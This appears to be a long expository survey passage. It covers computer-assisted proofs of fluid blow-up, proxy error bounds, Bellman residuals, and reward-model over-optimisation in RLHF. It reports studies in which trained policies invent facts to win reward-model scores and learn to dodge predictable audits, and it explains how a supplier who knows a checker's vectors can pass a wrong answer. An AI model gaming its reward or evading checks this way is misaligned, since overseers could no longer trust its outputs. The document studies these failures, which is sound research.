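On its own, the steady state Y = 1 is unstable. If Y starts slightly above 1, the gap grows like eˢ because the solution blows up slightly before T. This growth comes from guessing the blow-up time wrong, not from a change in the solution's shape. *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (Duruisseaux, Ganeshram and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to keep readjusting the position, scale and amplitude of the rescaled flow so that any remaining growth is a change in shape.

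### Chen and Hou's proof for a fluid with a wall

Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou used this approach to prove that a smooth, finite-energy flow can blow up under the Euler equations. The flow is inside a cylinder, is symmetric about the cylinder's axis and repeats along its length, and the singularity forms at the wall. *Analytic Finite-Rank Corrections for Singularly Weighted Estimates* (Chen and Hou, 2026) reviews the proof, which has three steps.

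First, they computed an approximate profile for the two-dimensional Boussinesq equations, which describe flow driven by differences in density and approximate the Euler equations near the singularity. Second, they wrote the exact flow as the approximate profile plus a perturbation. The perturbation changes through a linear term, a nonlinear term and the profile's residual. Third, they estimated all three terms. In simplified form, the size E of the perturbation satisfies

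dE/dt ≤ −λE + CE² + ε,

where t is now rescaled time. The number λ is the rate at which the linear term damps the perturbation, C limits the nonlinear term and ε limits the residual. If λ is positive and

4Cε < λ²,

then a perturbation that starts small enough stays small for ever.

To see why, suppose λ = 0.1, C = 10 and ε = 0.0001. The right-hand side is negative whenever E is between about 0.0011 and 0.0089, so a perturbation that starts below 0.0089 stays below it. If the damping rate were 0.05 instead, the largest allowed residual would fall from 0.00025 to 0.0000625, and the same profile would no longer be accurate enough.

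This is the Newton–Kantorovich condition in another form. Substituting B = 1/λ, L = 2C and r = ε into 2B²Lr gives 4Cε/λ². The formula for ρ gives 0.0011, the lower of the two values. But Newton–Kantorovich would produce an exact steady profile, whereas Chen and Hou prove that an exact flow stays close to the approximate profile until the flow blows up, so they call the singularity nearly self-similar. As the remaining time falls by a factor of 10, the vorticity rises by about the same factor and the width of the singular region shrinks by a factor of roughly 830.

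#### Choosing a norm with damping

Whether λ is positive depends on the norm. Chen and Hou consider a simplified equation near the singularity for η, the perturbation in one component of the density gradient. The flow carries η away from the singular point at a rate of about 0.5 along the wall and 5.5 perpendicular to it, while η grows at a rate of about 0.5.

In the maximum norm, η therefore grows like e^(0.5t). In the L² norm it grows like e^(3.5t), because the perturbation also spreads over an area that grows like e^(6t). Chen and Hou instead divide η by r³, where r is the distance from the singular point, and take the maximum. A piece of the perturbation moving along the wall grows like e^(0.5t), but r³ grows like e^(1.5t), so the ratio shrinks like e^(−t). For pieces that move away from the wall, it shrinks faster. Of the three norms, only the weighted one gives a positive λ for this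 simplified equation.

The weighted norm is finite only if the perturbation and the residual vanish like r³ at the singular point, and rounding errors don't. A leftover residual of 10⁻¹⁶ would have a weighted size of 10⁸ at a distance of 10⁻⁸, and it would grow without limit closer to the point. Computing with more digits would only reduce the distance at which the weighted residual becomes large. Chen and Hou therefore subtract a few explicit functions that cancel the unwanted terms of the residual's Taylor expansion exactly. Interval computations can then bound what is left.

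In return, the residual may be much larger away from the singularity than the single inequality 4Cε < λ² suggests, because the condition in the weighted maximum norm applies at each point separately.

#### Controlling the rest of the flow

The velocity at each point depends on the vorticity everywhere, which makes the linear term hard to estimate. General theorems bound the velocity, but their constants are too large, or not explicit enough, to prove that the damping outweighs it. Chen and Hou derived sharp estimates for the most irregular part of the velocity and approximated the smoother part by a finite number of explicit terms.

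They then solved the linear equation numerically for the response to each of those terms. The computed responses are approximate, so each leaves its own residual. They put those residuals back into the equation for the perturbation and prove that the damping outweighs them too. Other methods for splitting an operator this way often prove that a constant exists without giving its value, but a computer needs that value to check an inequality.

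### Profiles found by neural networks

In September 2025, a team that included Yongji Wang, Tristan Buckmaster and researchers at Google DeepMind used neural networks to find new approximate profiles for several fluid equations, including Euler flow with a wall. For some of them, the residual was close to the rounding limit of double precision. Many of the singularities these profiles describe are unstable, meaning that almost any small disturbance of the initial flow would prevent them. The inequality with a positive λ cannot hold for an unstable profile, but Newton–Kantorovich may still apply, because a derivative that amplifies some perturbations can still have a bounded inverse. One can then choose the initial flow to avoid the growing perturbations.

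The extra precision helps because B appears squared in the condition. If L = 10, a residual of 10⁻⁵ is small enough only when B is at most about 71, but a residual of 10⁻¹³ allows B up to about 700,000. A profile with a tiny residual is therefore a promising start even for an ill-conditioned problem, but it remains a candidate until someone proves a bound on B.

#### A candidate on the whole space

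*Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, September 2026) presents a candidate singularity for a fluid with no walls. The team trained a PINN on the profile equations of a singularity that travels along the axis of symmetry, and learned its speed during training. The zero function satisfies these equations exactly, so they had to add constraints to exclude it and other degenerate solutions. With the widely used optimiser Adam, the mean squared residual typically levelled off at about 10⁻⁴, and more elaborate optimisers reduced it to about 10⁻¹⁰.

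The team converted the network into splines, which are polynomials joined end to end, and bounded the splines' residuals with interval arithmetic. The table gives the largest residual in one of the profile equations, for the network at 100 million random points and for the splines everywhere in the region.

| Region | Largest sampled residual of the network | Certified bound for the splines |
|---|---|---|
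| Within 0.1 of the chosen centre | 0.00000034 | 0.00000035 |
| Within 1 | 0.000033 | 0.000034 |
| Within 10 | 0.000057 | 0.000058 |
| Whole domain | 0.0036 | 0.0037 |

The sampling step is therefore sound. The residual is also smallest near the centre, where a singular weight would magnify it most. The splines' root-mean-square residual over the whole domain is 0.000057.

Whether that is small enough depends on λ and C. With the illustrative values λ = 0.1 and C = 10, the limit on ε was 0.00025. Lowering λ to 0.01 would reduce it to 0.0000025. The published averages are also unweighted, whereas the stability argument uses weighted norms. Duruisseaux and colleagues reduce that argument to a long but finite list of estimates, but they leave open whether the certified constants will have enough margin.

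The evidence is mixed. After tuning the weights numerically, Ganeshram and colleagues found damping in most of the domain, but not in two neighbourhoods where the rescaled flow is nearly stationary and so does not carry perturbations away. They propose a more singular weight for one and a norm that includes higher derivatives for the other. When they used training to determine the rate at which the singularity shrinks, the exponent settled near 1/2, the value earlier theory had singled out.

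Hou and others studied a family of equations in which a parameter runs from 0 to 1, with the Euler equations at 1. Their simulations showed a travelling singularity for values up to 0.3 but not at 0.4, and the computed profile became less stable as the parameter rose. The PINN found profiles all the way to 1. Ganeshram and colleagues reasonably conclude that the profiles don't necessarily cease to exist where the singularity disappears from simulations. But a PINN solves the steady equations without following the flow through time, so it can find unstable profiles as easily as stable ones. Finding a profile at 1 is therefore no evidence that the profile is stable there.

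Calculating the eigenvalues of a discretised version of the linear term would not settle the matter. Duruisseaux and colleagues point out that such a calculation leaves out fine ripples below the grid's resolution, and that perturbations can grow for a while even if every eigenvalue indicates decay. For example, consider

x′ = −x + 1,000y, y′ = −y.

Both eigenvalues are −1, so every solution eventually decays. But starting from x = 0 and y = 1, x climbs to about 368 before it falls. In a nonlinear equation, growth like that could carry the perturbation out of the region where the estimates hold. As with the Jordan block, the growth occurs because all the eigenvectors lie along a single line, here y = 0, so the matrix is far from normal.

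The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called the profile a promising candidate that appears numerically stable, but thought that a rigorous proof of stability might still take an enormous effort. The broader question of whether smooth flows can blow up no longer depends on this candidate. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, also from September 2026, proves that they can do so on the whole space without any external force. Its construction repeatedly amplifies small, localised oscillations and does not use a self-similar profile. It is still unknown whether the particular kind of singularity suggested by the PINN's candidate occurs.

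### The unforced Navier–Stokes proof

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, making heavy use of AI, proved that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an external force. OpenAI's proof two months earlier had required a force. Alpöge and Buckmaster first computed an approximate solution that is discretely self-similar, then used rigorous perturbation theory to find an exact solution nearby. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that experts had expected this strategy might work.

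A discretely self-similar flow looks the same only after zooming in by a particular factor, and may change shape between repetitions. In rescaled variables it is a cycle instead of a steady state, so the residual must be small throughout the cycle, and the linear estimate must cover how a perturbation evolves over a full cycle.

As of 21 November, other people could not yet check the whole proof. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, Alpöge and Buckmaster had released a 79-page paper and about 600,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The Lean proof assumes that a numerical profile with certain properties exists, but they had not released the profile or the separate interval-arithmetic check, which uses 128-bit numbers. In the paper, they gave only a cryptographic hash of the profile (a short code calculated from the file) and promised to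 release the file soon.

Readers can use the hash to confirm later that the released file is the one Alpöge and Buckmaster used, but they cannot calculate a residual from the hash. So at that date, outsiders could check the step from a suitable profile to a blow-up, but not the numbers showing that the profile is suitable. The Euler candidate, by contrast, has published bounds on its residual but lacks the step to an exact solution.

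### Proving that a solution is not unique

Mathematicians have used computers in a similar way to prove results about overhanging water waves and the instability of flow between parallel plates. They can also prove that a problem fails Hadamard's uniqueness condition. *On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026) does this for flows that spread out from a point as time passes.

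The argument again starts with a change of variables, u(t, x) = t^(−1/2) V(s, y), with s = log t and y = x/√t. A self-similar flow becomes a steady state V = U. Suppose U is unstable, so some perturbation grows like e^(as) with a positive rate a. Since s = log t, the perturbation's size in these variables is t^a, which tends to zero as t → 0. The steady state and the perturbed flow therefore start from the same data and then separate.

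This proof requires an unstable direction, which would have spoiled Chen and Hou's argument. The initial flow cannot be smooth, because a smooth initial flow has only one solution for at least a short time.

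## Proxies that a learning system is trained to reduce

Bounds that lead from a residual to an error are cases of a more general pattern. A proxy bound is a function ψ, with ψ(t) tending to zero as t tends to zero, such that

true error ≤ ψ(proxy).

For a linear system, the proxy is the size of the residual and ψ(t) = ‖A⁻¹‖t. For the cooling rod's temperature halfway between time 0 and the measurement, ψ(t) = √(Mt), where M is the prior bound.

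The bound must also specify which answers and situations it covers. The proxy and the error may rise and fall together among typical answers, but training searches for answers with a small proxy and can find an atypical one with a large error, such as a PINN solution that oscillates between sample points. The function ψ may also differ between situations. Each game has some ε small enough to ensure that a proposal is near a Nash equilibrium, but this doesn't help us choose ε for a new game.

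### Surrogate losses in classification

A classifier sorts cases into two classes, labelled 1 and −1, such as spam and ordinary mail. It computes a score f(x) from each case's features x and predicts the label with the same sign as the score. The aim is a low error rate, but slightly changing the scores usually leaves that rate unchanged, so it gives no indication of which way to adjust them. Training programs therefore reduce a surrogate loss, such as the average of (1 − y f(x))², where y is the correct label.

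Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved a proxy bound for such losses. The excess error is the error rate minus the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve, and the excess loss is the corresponding difference for the surrogate. For the squared loss,

excess error ≤ √(excess loss),

so an excess loss of 0.01 allows at most 0.1 excess error, or 10 percentage points.

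To see why, suppose that cases with features x have the label 1 with probability η. The expected loss of a score a is

η(1 − a)² + (1 − η)(1 + a)² = 4η(1 − η) + (a − (2η − 1))².

The best score at x is 2η − 1, which has the sign of the more likely label. Any score with the wrong sign has an excess loss of at least (2η − 1)² and raises the error rate at x by |2η − 1|. The squared excess error at x is therefore at most the excess loss at x. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the same bound holds when both quantities are averaged over the whole population before the error is squared.

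The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose every case has a 55% chance of the label 1 and a classifier gives every case a score just below zero. It is wrong 55% of the time, compared with 45% for the best possible classifier, but its excess loss is barely above 0.01. The bound can be tighter when the labels are clearer. If one of the two labels has a probability of at least 90% in each case, then |2η − 1| is at least 0.8, and an excess loss of 0.01 allows at most 0.0125 excess error.

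The choice of loss also matters. An excess loss of 0.01 allows an excess error of at most 0.01 with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), and at most about 0.14 with the exponential loss, e^(−y f(x)). Bartlett and colleagues show that a bound of this kind exists exactly when the loss is classification-calibrated, meaning that wherever one label is more likely, scores with the wrong sign can't come arbitrarily close to the lowest expected loss. A convex loss is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope. The loss e^(−2m) for m ≤ 0 and e^(−m) for m > 0, where m = y f(x), is convex and decreasing but has a kink at zero. When η, the probability that y = 1, is between 1/3 and 2/3, the best score is zero, so a score slightly on the wrong side adds almost nothing to the loss but can add up to 33 percentage points to the error rate.

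Unlike a residual, the excess loss usually cannot be computed directly, because the lowest possible loss is unknown. In the 55% example, the lowest possible loss is 0.99, but someone who sees only a loss of 1.00 cannot tell whether the classifier is nearly ideal or the labels are easy to predict and the classifier is useless.

#### When the model class is restricted

The theorem compares a classifier with the best function of any kind, but training chooses from a limited class. Suppose that 90% of cases have x = 1 and the label 1, while the other 10% have x = 10 and the label −1. The only classifiers available are f(x) = cx. Any positive c is wrong on 10% of cases. The squared loss is

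0.9(1 − c)² + 0.1(1 + 10c)²,

which is smallest at c ≈ −0.009, and that classifier is wrong on 90% of cases. Compared with the best members of the class, its excess loss is zero and its excess error is 80 percentage points. The theorem is still true, because an unrestricted function could reach a loss of zero. Measured against that function, the excess loss is 0.999, and the bound allows an excess error of almost 100%.

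H-consistency bounds, where H is the class, make this problem explicit. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) says they relate the two excesses within H, with an extra term, the minimizability gap. The gap is the lowest average loss in H minus the average from choosing the best member of H separately for each x. Here, choosing separately would give zero loss, so the gap is 0.999. More training can't reduce the gap, because it depends only on the class and the data. The gap is zero for an unrestricted class, but *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that it is generally not zero for a restricted one.

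### Bellman residuals

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent moves between states, takes actions and receives rewards. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The value V(s) of a state s is the expected total of future rewards under that policy, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is below 1. Values satisfy the Bellman equation

V(s) = r(s) + γ E[V(s′)],

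where r(s) is the expected reward in s, s′ is the next state and E denotes the average over possible next states. For a proposed value function W, the Bellman residual is W(s) − r(s) − γ E[W(s′)].

Let D = W − V be the error. Subtracting the two equations shows that the residual equals D(s) − γ E[D(s′)]. The argument for Shapley's stochastic games then gives

largest error ≤ largest residual / (1 − γ).

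With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the factor is 100.

The same identity shows that the error is at least 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.5, times the largest residual. Errors anywhere between these limits are possible. If W is too high by 100 in every state, the residual is 100 − 99 = 1. If W is alternately too high by 1 and too low by 1 along the agent's path, the residual has size 1.99, so choosing the proposal with the smaller residual would mean choosing the one with 100 times the error.

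#### Missing transitions

The bound requires the residual in every state the policy can reach, but a dataset may not include them all. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. Both true values are then zero. If the dataset contains only the transition from state 1, the sampled residual is W(1) − 0.99 W(2). The proposal W(1) = 99 and W(2) = 100 makes this residual zero, as does any multiple of it, so the error can be arbitrarily large. For the original proposal, adding a transition from state 2 would reveal a residual of 1, and the bound would then be 100, which is the actual error in state 2.

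In *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016) studied how closely a policy's values satisfy the Bellman equation for the best possible policy. They proved that the policy's average loss of value is at most C/(1 − γ) times its average residual. C is the largest ratio, across states, of the best policy's discounted share of visits to a state to that state's share of the sample. If the best policy makes 20% of its discounted visits to a state that supplies 1% of the sample, C is at least 20, and with γ = 0.99 the multiplier C/(1 − γ) is at least 2,000. If the sample omits that state, C is infinite.

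They tested this on 100 randomly generated problems with 30 states each. Reducing the residual worked as well as maximising the value directly only when states were sampled as often as the best policy visits them. As the mismatch grew, the residual stayed low, but the resulting policies became no better than the initial ones. Direct maximisation was unaffected. In practice, nobody can sample from the best policy, because the goal is to find it.

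*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) found the same weakness with neural networks and simulated robots. The paper compared two ways of estimating the values of a fixed policy. Residual minimisation adjusts W(s) and W(s′) together to reduce the squared residual. Fitted evaluation holds W(s′) fixed as a target, moves W(s) towards it, and then updates the target. The table gives the results for a simulated humanoid. The data came from increasingly noisy versions of the policy, and the errors are percentages of the average true value.

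| Noise level | Squared residual, residual minimisation | Error, residual minimisation | Squared residual, fitted evaluation | Error, fitted evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 6% | 45.6 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 69% | 138 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 70% | 634 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 484 | 10% |

At the highest noise level, the method with the larger error had a squared residual almost 7,000 times smaller. Residual minimisation can change the values of states missing from the data until the equation balances, as in the two-state example. Fitted evaluation can't do this directly, because it holds its targets fixed. But its own loss is no better as a measure of error, so its advantage comes from how it searches. In one setting, where the data came from the policy itself, the residual was still strongly correlated with error among networks trained by the same method.

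*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reproduced the failure in an economic model where the decision is how much capital to keep for the next period. Reducing the residual on 2,000 transitions under the best policy did not produce accurate values for choices that policy never makes.

#### Random transitions

Randomness causes a separate problem, even with unlimited data. The residual contains an average over next states, but each recorded transition shows only one of them. Squaring the difference for each transition and then averaging gives

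(true residual)² + γ² · (variance of W(s′)),

when the reward itself is not random. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) therefore calls the squared sample difference a biased proxy.

Suppose a starting state leads with equal probability to A, which gives a reward of 10, or B, which gives −10, and the episode then ends. The true values of A and B are 10 and −10. With γ = 0.99, the squared temporal-difference errors for these values total 98 per episode on average. The values 5.05 and −5.05 lower that total to 49.5, so training to reduce it produces values about half the correct size. Sampling two independent next states for each transition would remove the bias, but recorded data seldom contain them.

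*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by multiplying the residual by a function called a critic, averaging the product, and searching for the critic that makes the average largest. One next state is enough because the average contains no square. Critics play the same role as test functions in the dual norm, and too small a set of critics can likewise miss a large residual.

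*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives a guarantee that assumes Bellman completeness, which means that for every candidate W, the function r(s) + γ E[W(s′)] is also in the class of candidates, so a program can estimate it by regression. This handles random transitions but doesn't make up for transitions missing from the data.

*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the residual over all states with the same predicted value. If a program predicts 0 for both states A and B, their residuals of −10 and 10 average to zero, but each prediction is wrong by 10. The paper's bound on the error therefore includes a second term for the information lost when states share a prediction.

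### Learned reward models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences by scoring each response. Training then adjusts the language model, called the policy, to produce responses with higher scores. The reward model's error is the difference between its scores and the true reward. The trained policy's regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy.

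In 2024, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved that a low average error on the training distribution does not guarantee low regret. If the distribution covers every possibility, a small enough error does guarantee it, but how small depends on the distribution. For any fixed positive error, some distributions still allow large regret.

Suppose one response in 10,000 from the original model is a confident fabrication with a true reward of 0, which the reward model scores as 1. The other responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The reward model's mean squared error on the original model's responses is only 0.0001. But the policy with the highest score always fabricates, so its regret is 0.9. If fabrications were one in a million, the mean squared error would fall to 0.000001, but the regret would still be 0.9. Therefore no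 single ψ can work for all distributions.

If every response has a probability of at least p, then no score can be wrong by more than √(mean squared error/p), and the regret is at most twice that. With p = 0.0001, a mean squared error of 0.00000025 ensures a regret of at most 0.1. This bound is of little use for language, because there are so many possible responses that some have almost no probability.

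#### Limiting how far the policy moves

A guarantee returns if the policy can't move too far from the original. Let π₀(y) and π(y) be the probabilities that the original and trained policies give to a response y, and let d(y) be the reward model's error on it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ π(y)|d(y)| ≤ √C · √(Σ π₀(y)d(y)²), where C = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y).

The left-hand side is the average error on the trained policy's responses. The last factor is the root-mean-square error on the original policy's responses, which developers can estimate. Multiplying it by the square root of the coverage coefficient C gives an upper bound on the average error. C equals 1 if the policy has not changed, and 10,000 if the policy always fabricates. If it always fabricates, the bound is √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, exactly the error in the score.

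Suppose training finds the highest-scoring policy among those with C ≤ 25. Its regret compared with any other policy in that group is at most 2 × √25 × 0.01 = 0.1, and it can fabricate in at most 5% of its responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) proves that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor using only the mean squared error and C.

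*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes a correlation between the proxy and the true reward instead of a small error. In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, but a controller could raise the average speed by keeping slow cars off the road, which would lengthen their drivers' journeys. The paper proves that maximising the proxy minus a penalty on the χ² divergence, which is C − 1, guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. When actions affect later states, the penalty has to compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, because a small change in actions can lead to unfamiliar states.

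RLHF usually penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), rather than C. KL divergence increases much less than C when a rare response becomes more likely. Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to 1% gives a KL divergence of only 0.15 but a C of about 100,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a KL penalty gives no protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Moving probability q to a response that originally had probability p adds roughly q log(1/p) to the KL divergence. With heavy tails, the overestimates available at probability p grow faster than log(1/p) as p shrinks. A policy can then raise its score without limit while its KL divergence stays close to zero and its true reward does not improve.

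### Why optimisation finds the errors

Reward models tend to be least accurate on rare responses. An error of size 1 on a response with probability p adds only p to the mean squared error, so training does little to correct it, and the data may contain no examples of the response. Optimising the policy for high scores then also favours responses that the reward model overrates, because a score is the true reward plus an error. Once the policy gives such a response often, the original measurement of the reward model's accuracy no longer applies.

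The effect is easy to calculate for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The table continues the fabrication example, using the same reward model in every row.

| Responses drawn | Chance of choosing a fabrication | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
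| 1,000 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Up to about 100 draws, the score is an excellent guide to the true reward. After that, the score keeps rising while the true reward falls sharply. Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-N is at most a term that shrinks like 1/N plus a term that grows like √N times the root-mean-square error. They also show that this growth can occur.

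Their alternative maximises the score with a χ² penalty, which makes a response's probability increase in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. In the example, a penalty weight of 0.01 gives a fabrication rate of 0.23% and an average true reward of 0.85. This reward is slightly below that of the best row in the table, but it does not collapse as more responses are drawn. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while their method's accuracy did not fall. The method still requires choosing a penalty weight, and the ideal weight depends on the unknown error.

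Optimising a proxy doesn't always reduce the true reward. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, on average half of any increase in the score is an increase in true reward, however high the score goes. The true reward falls only if the highest scores come mostly from errors, as they do here and when errors are heavy-tailed.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

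Nobody can measure the true reward of a language model's responses exactly, so experiments substitute a stronger model's score, called the gold reward. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that as a policy moved away from the original model, the proxy score kept rising while the gold reward peaked and then fell. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this pattern recurs across training methods and model sizes, and can begin during the first pass through the training data.

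In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the model trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak gold rating.

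In one comparison, the writer and both judges each had 4 billion parameters. The writer trained by the reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501. At that step, a writer trained by a reasoning judge with no special training was rated 542. The writer trained by the immediate judge peaked at 961. The reasoning and immediate judges were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. The gold model matched readers' votes on 79% of human-written pairs, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive.

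In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models, based on the Qwen and Llama families of language models, that were both 79.8% accurate on held-out preferences. They used each one to train policies from both families. Between 41% and 66% of the rise in proxy score had no matching rise in gold reward. The gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

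The two reward models had equal accuracy figures, but training on them led to opposite faults, which those figures did not reveal. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to signs of diligence, such as advice on how to look up an answer. Policies trained on it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% and 21% before this training.

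Faults grew during training when they raised the score, but a reward model's failure to penalise a fault was not enough to make it grow. Neither reward model penalised answers that agreed with a user's mistaken suggestion, but neither scored them above correct answers, and training left the tendency to give such answers almost unchanged.

Wang, Du and colleagues also tested random audits, which replaced some proxy scores with gold rewards and penalized responses whose proxy scores had been too high. With the expected penalty held constant, frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. When the audits instead targeted responses on which two reward models disagreed by more than a set threshold, slightly more responses than expected fell just below it. This is early evidence that a policy can learn to avoid a predictable check.

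Accuracy can also mislead for a reason unrelated to rare errors. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses a policy is likely to produce, training improves the policy only slowly. This could happen even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Still, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which accuracy on human preferences predicted the outcome of RLHF better than the other measures tested. Accuracy can therefore help someone choose between reward models, but it sets no limit on the regret of the one chosen.

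More preference data allows more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses whose true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the KL divergence is at most K and the reward model learns from M comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

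where p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log n) above average. The formula suggests letting K grow no faster than the logarithm of M. A larger K allows the policy to move further than the comparisons can guide it.

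They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward was nearly linear in √(log M), which grows by only 40% as the number of comparisons grows 500-fold. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, and the tests have yet to be repeated with human preferences and full policy training.

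## Checks that guarantee what they test

A reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses doesn't limit its errors on other responses, and optimisation tends to produce responses that the model misjudges. Some other checks take little computation and come with a proof that covers every possible answer, including answers designed to deceive the checker. Each proof guarantees one exact claim, which may be narrower than it first appears.

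### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B by the usual method takes n³ multiplications. Suppose a supplier has done this work and reports that the product is C. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a much faster way to check it:

1. Choose a vector x by tossing a fair coin for each entry, writing 0 for tails and 1 for heads.
2. Compute Bx, then A(Bx), and separately Cx.
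3. Reject C if A(Bx) and Cx differ.

This takes at most 3n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, that is 300 million instead of a trillion.

The difference A(Bx) − Cx equals Dx, where D = AB − C. If C is correct, D is zero and C always passes. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dx is then

s + d·xⱼ,

where s comes from the other entries of x. Whatever those entries are, xⱼ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the result is equally likely to be s or s + d. At most one of these is zero, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2. With 20 independent vectors, the chance that it passes every time is at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

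For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If C has 51 in place of 50, then Dx = (0, −x₂), and C passes exactly when x₂ = 0. This happens with probability 1/2, so no smaller bound would hold for every wrong matrix.

If a 10,000-by-10,000 product has a single wrong entry, comparing 20 randomly chosen entries with their correct values would find it only once in about five million attempts. Freivalds' check finds it easily because the wrong entry changes Cx for half of all the vectors x. The residual of a differential equation has no such property, so thousands of random points could miss a large residual on a short stretch of the rod.

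The bound limits how often a wrong product passes, but it doesn't limit the chance that a product that passed is wrong. If a supplier submits a million wrong products and no correct ones, about one may pass, and any that passes will be wrong.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounding, even a correct product leaves small differences, so the check needs a tolerance τ. If |d| > 2τ, s and s + d cannot both lie between −τ and τ, so each vector still has at least an even chance of exposing the error. Passing 20 times is therefore strong evidence that no entry of C is wrong by more than 2τ, ignoring rounding in the check itself.

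#### Why the vectors must stay hidden

C must not depend on the coin tosses. If the supplier knows that x will be (1, 1), they can add 1 to the entry 19 and subtract 1 from the entry 22. The resulting matrix, with rows (20, 21) and (43, 50), is wrong but passes, because the sum of each row is unchanged. Using 20 known vectors doesn't help if n is larger than 20. Some nonzero row then gives zero when multiplied by each of the 20 vectors, and the supplier can add this row to any row of AB. A PINN with a zero residual at fixed collocation points can be wrong for the same reason.

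The checker should therefore choose a new x after receiving each C. If the checker reuses one vector, the supplier can raise a single entry in column j of a correct product and see whether the result passes. It passes only if xⱼ = 0, so n submissions reveal the whole vector. With 20 new vectors for each submission, the chance that any of a thousand wrong products passes is less than one in a thousand.

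### Testing whether a function is linear

A similar test works on a program that the checker can run but not inspect. Suppose the program takes a string x of n bits and returns one bit, f(x). Bits add modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0, and strings add bit by bit. The function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for every x and y. Each linear function adds up the bits at some fixed set of positions.

In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proposed testing whether a function f is linear by choosing x and y at random and checking that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). A linear function always passes. For functions of bits, a sharper theorem from a few years later shows that if the test fails with probability ε, f differs from some linear function on at most a fraction ε of the inputs.

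To prove this, compare f with each linear function ℓ. Let c_ℓ be the fraction of inputs on which f and ℓ agree, minus the fraction on which they disagree. Fourier analysis shows that the squares of these numbers add up to 1, and that their cubes add up to the test's pass rate minus its failure rate, which is 1 − 2ε. If c is the largest of the numbers, then

1 − 2ε = Σ c_ℓ³ ≤ c · Σ c_ℓ² = c.

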